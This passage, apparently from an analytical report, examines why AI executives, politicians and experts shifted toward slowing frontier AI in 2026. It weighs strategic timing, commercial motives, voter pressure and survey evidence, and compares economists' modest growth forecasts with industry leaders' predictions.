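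Leaders reacted fastest to one another. Altman and Musk answered Amodei's September essay the same day, and OpenAI followed his November essay within hours. Probably no one rethought the dangers of AI that quickly. Altman had been talking about a slower pace since July, and he said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei's essay probably affected when Altman spoke, and perhaps what he was willing to promise, more than what he believed.

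A leader can have good reason to wait for others. Suppose an executive thinks that slowing down would be worth 10 points to her company if its rivals joined in, and would cost it 20 points if they didn't. If p is the chance that they join, she should slow down when:

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0

This requires p to be above two-thirds. If a rival's announcement raises p from 50% to 75%, she should change her decision even though her opinion of the danger is the same.

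Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing ahead whatever its rivals do. Announcements would not be enough in that situation, because no company could trust the others' promises without outside enforcement. Amodei's request for legislation makes sense if he sees the situation this way.

Leaders' earlier views predict their responses in 2026 better than the news they heard does. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, and Musk had signed the pause letter. Zuckerberg had signed neither and did not back a general slowdown. The summer's events seem to have moved people who already feared advanced AI towards acting and to have persuaded few others, though this comparison covers only five people.

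### Commercial interest and voters

Critics see commercial motives in Amodei's essays. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. The investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives.

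Altman and Musk supported Amodei, which counts somewhat against Karpf's reading, because companies that are behind should oppose a slowdown if it mainly protects the leader. But both men had interests too. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman told *Fortune* on the day of Amodei's essay that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given concerns about safety. OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that 2027 was the earliest likely date, so Altman may have given up little.

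Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay it announced in November. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. Amodei's essay about slowing down also advertised Anthropic's product by mentioning that Claude had helped the company replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

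The timing also makes it harder to explain Amodei's warnings as commercial. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If Amodei had spoken of danger only to attract investors, he would have had less reason to delay a model after they had invested. He may still have been thinking of regulators or future customers.

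Commercial interest explains the details of leaders' proposals better than their decision to speak. Nadella asked for room for open models and for more than a few companies. Willison notes that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign a letter that July supporting open ones. Anthropic instead warned of misuse and asked for action against companies that copy others' models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage for its stated aims and sometimes doesn't.

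Executives also have to satisfy their employees. About four days before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. Amodei has said that many recruits join Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, so a chief executive who ignored such concerns could lose staff to rivals.

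Voters probably matter more to politicians. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that a moratorium on data centres was already gaining mainstream support among House Democrats by 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The break-in therefore can't have started that movement, but concern among Democratic voters could have, since polls had shown it rising for more than a year. Trump's accord came five weeks before midterm elections, when large majorities of both parties' supporters wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats then won sweeping victories, and The Business Times reported that these and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Politicians may also have helped create the opinions they appeared to follow, since voters take cues from party leaders.

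### What advisers, executives and legislators say

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how AI and its governance would affect the world by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented.

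The summer's break-ins are a small test of the first prediction. They contributed to a voluntary accord within ten weeks, but in late November Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules. The experts might reply that an accident that hurt nobody was not serious enough. Their answers are also about what would make governments act, not what would change officials' beliefs.

They were divided over how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens. Almost 70% thought AI companies would be the most powerful non-state organisations by then. Someone who holds that view has a reason to distrust rules the companies write for themselves.

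Executives in other industries have been divided too. At a Yale University summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58% said it never could or that they weren't worried. The poll came two weeks after the extinction statement and covered only people at one event, so it can't show whether the statement influenced them.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024 and had risen ninefold since 2016. These counts measure how much attention legislators give AI but not their opinions of it, since praise for a local data centre counts the same as a warning about extinction.

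In an experiment for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to send different emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Emails that told a story about AI were about as effective as emails with expert information at getting legislators to engage, for example by clicking on a link. This suggests that one vivid incident could draw as much political attention as a long record of test results, though it doesn't show that either kind of email changed anyone's opinion.

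### Economists

Many leaders predict large economic changes from AI. Amodei has suggested that it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists expect much smaller changes. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The median AI company employee therefore expected no faster growth than the median economist, although AI industry leaders make some of the most dramatic predictions. Government and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

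Respondents also forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do. Even in this scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%.

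| | Current level or usual forecast | Economists' forecast with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 1.7–2.0% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, by 2050 | 62% | 55% |

An economy growing at 2.5% a year is 64% larger after 20 years, while one growing at 3.5% almost doubles. Still, the United States grew at about 3.5% a year after the Second World War. Economists gave several reasons for expecting no greater break with the past, including slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. The experts attributed about half of the fall in the labour force, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

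Few economists thought AI progress would stall. On average, they gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from when they expected such AI to arrive.

This helps explain why a capability milestone might hardly change an economist's growth forecast. Suppose that impressive results lead her to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, and that she expects growth to be one percentage point higher if it happens. Her overall forecast should rise by only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points, which might not reveal how much her view of the technology had changed.

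An economist who warns about job losses has not necessarily come to expect rapid growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on AI's economic effects, he told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Both forecasts can be true if companies replace workers with machines that do the work only slightly more cheaply.
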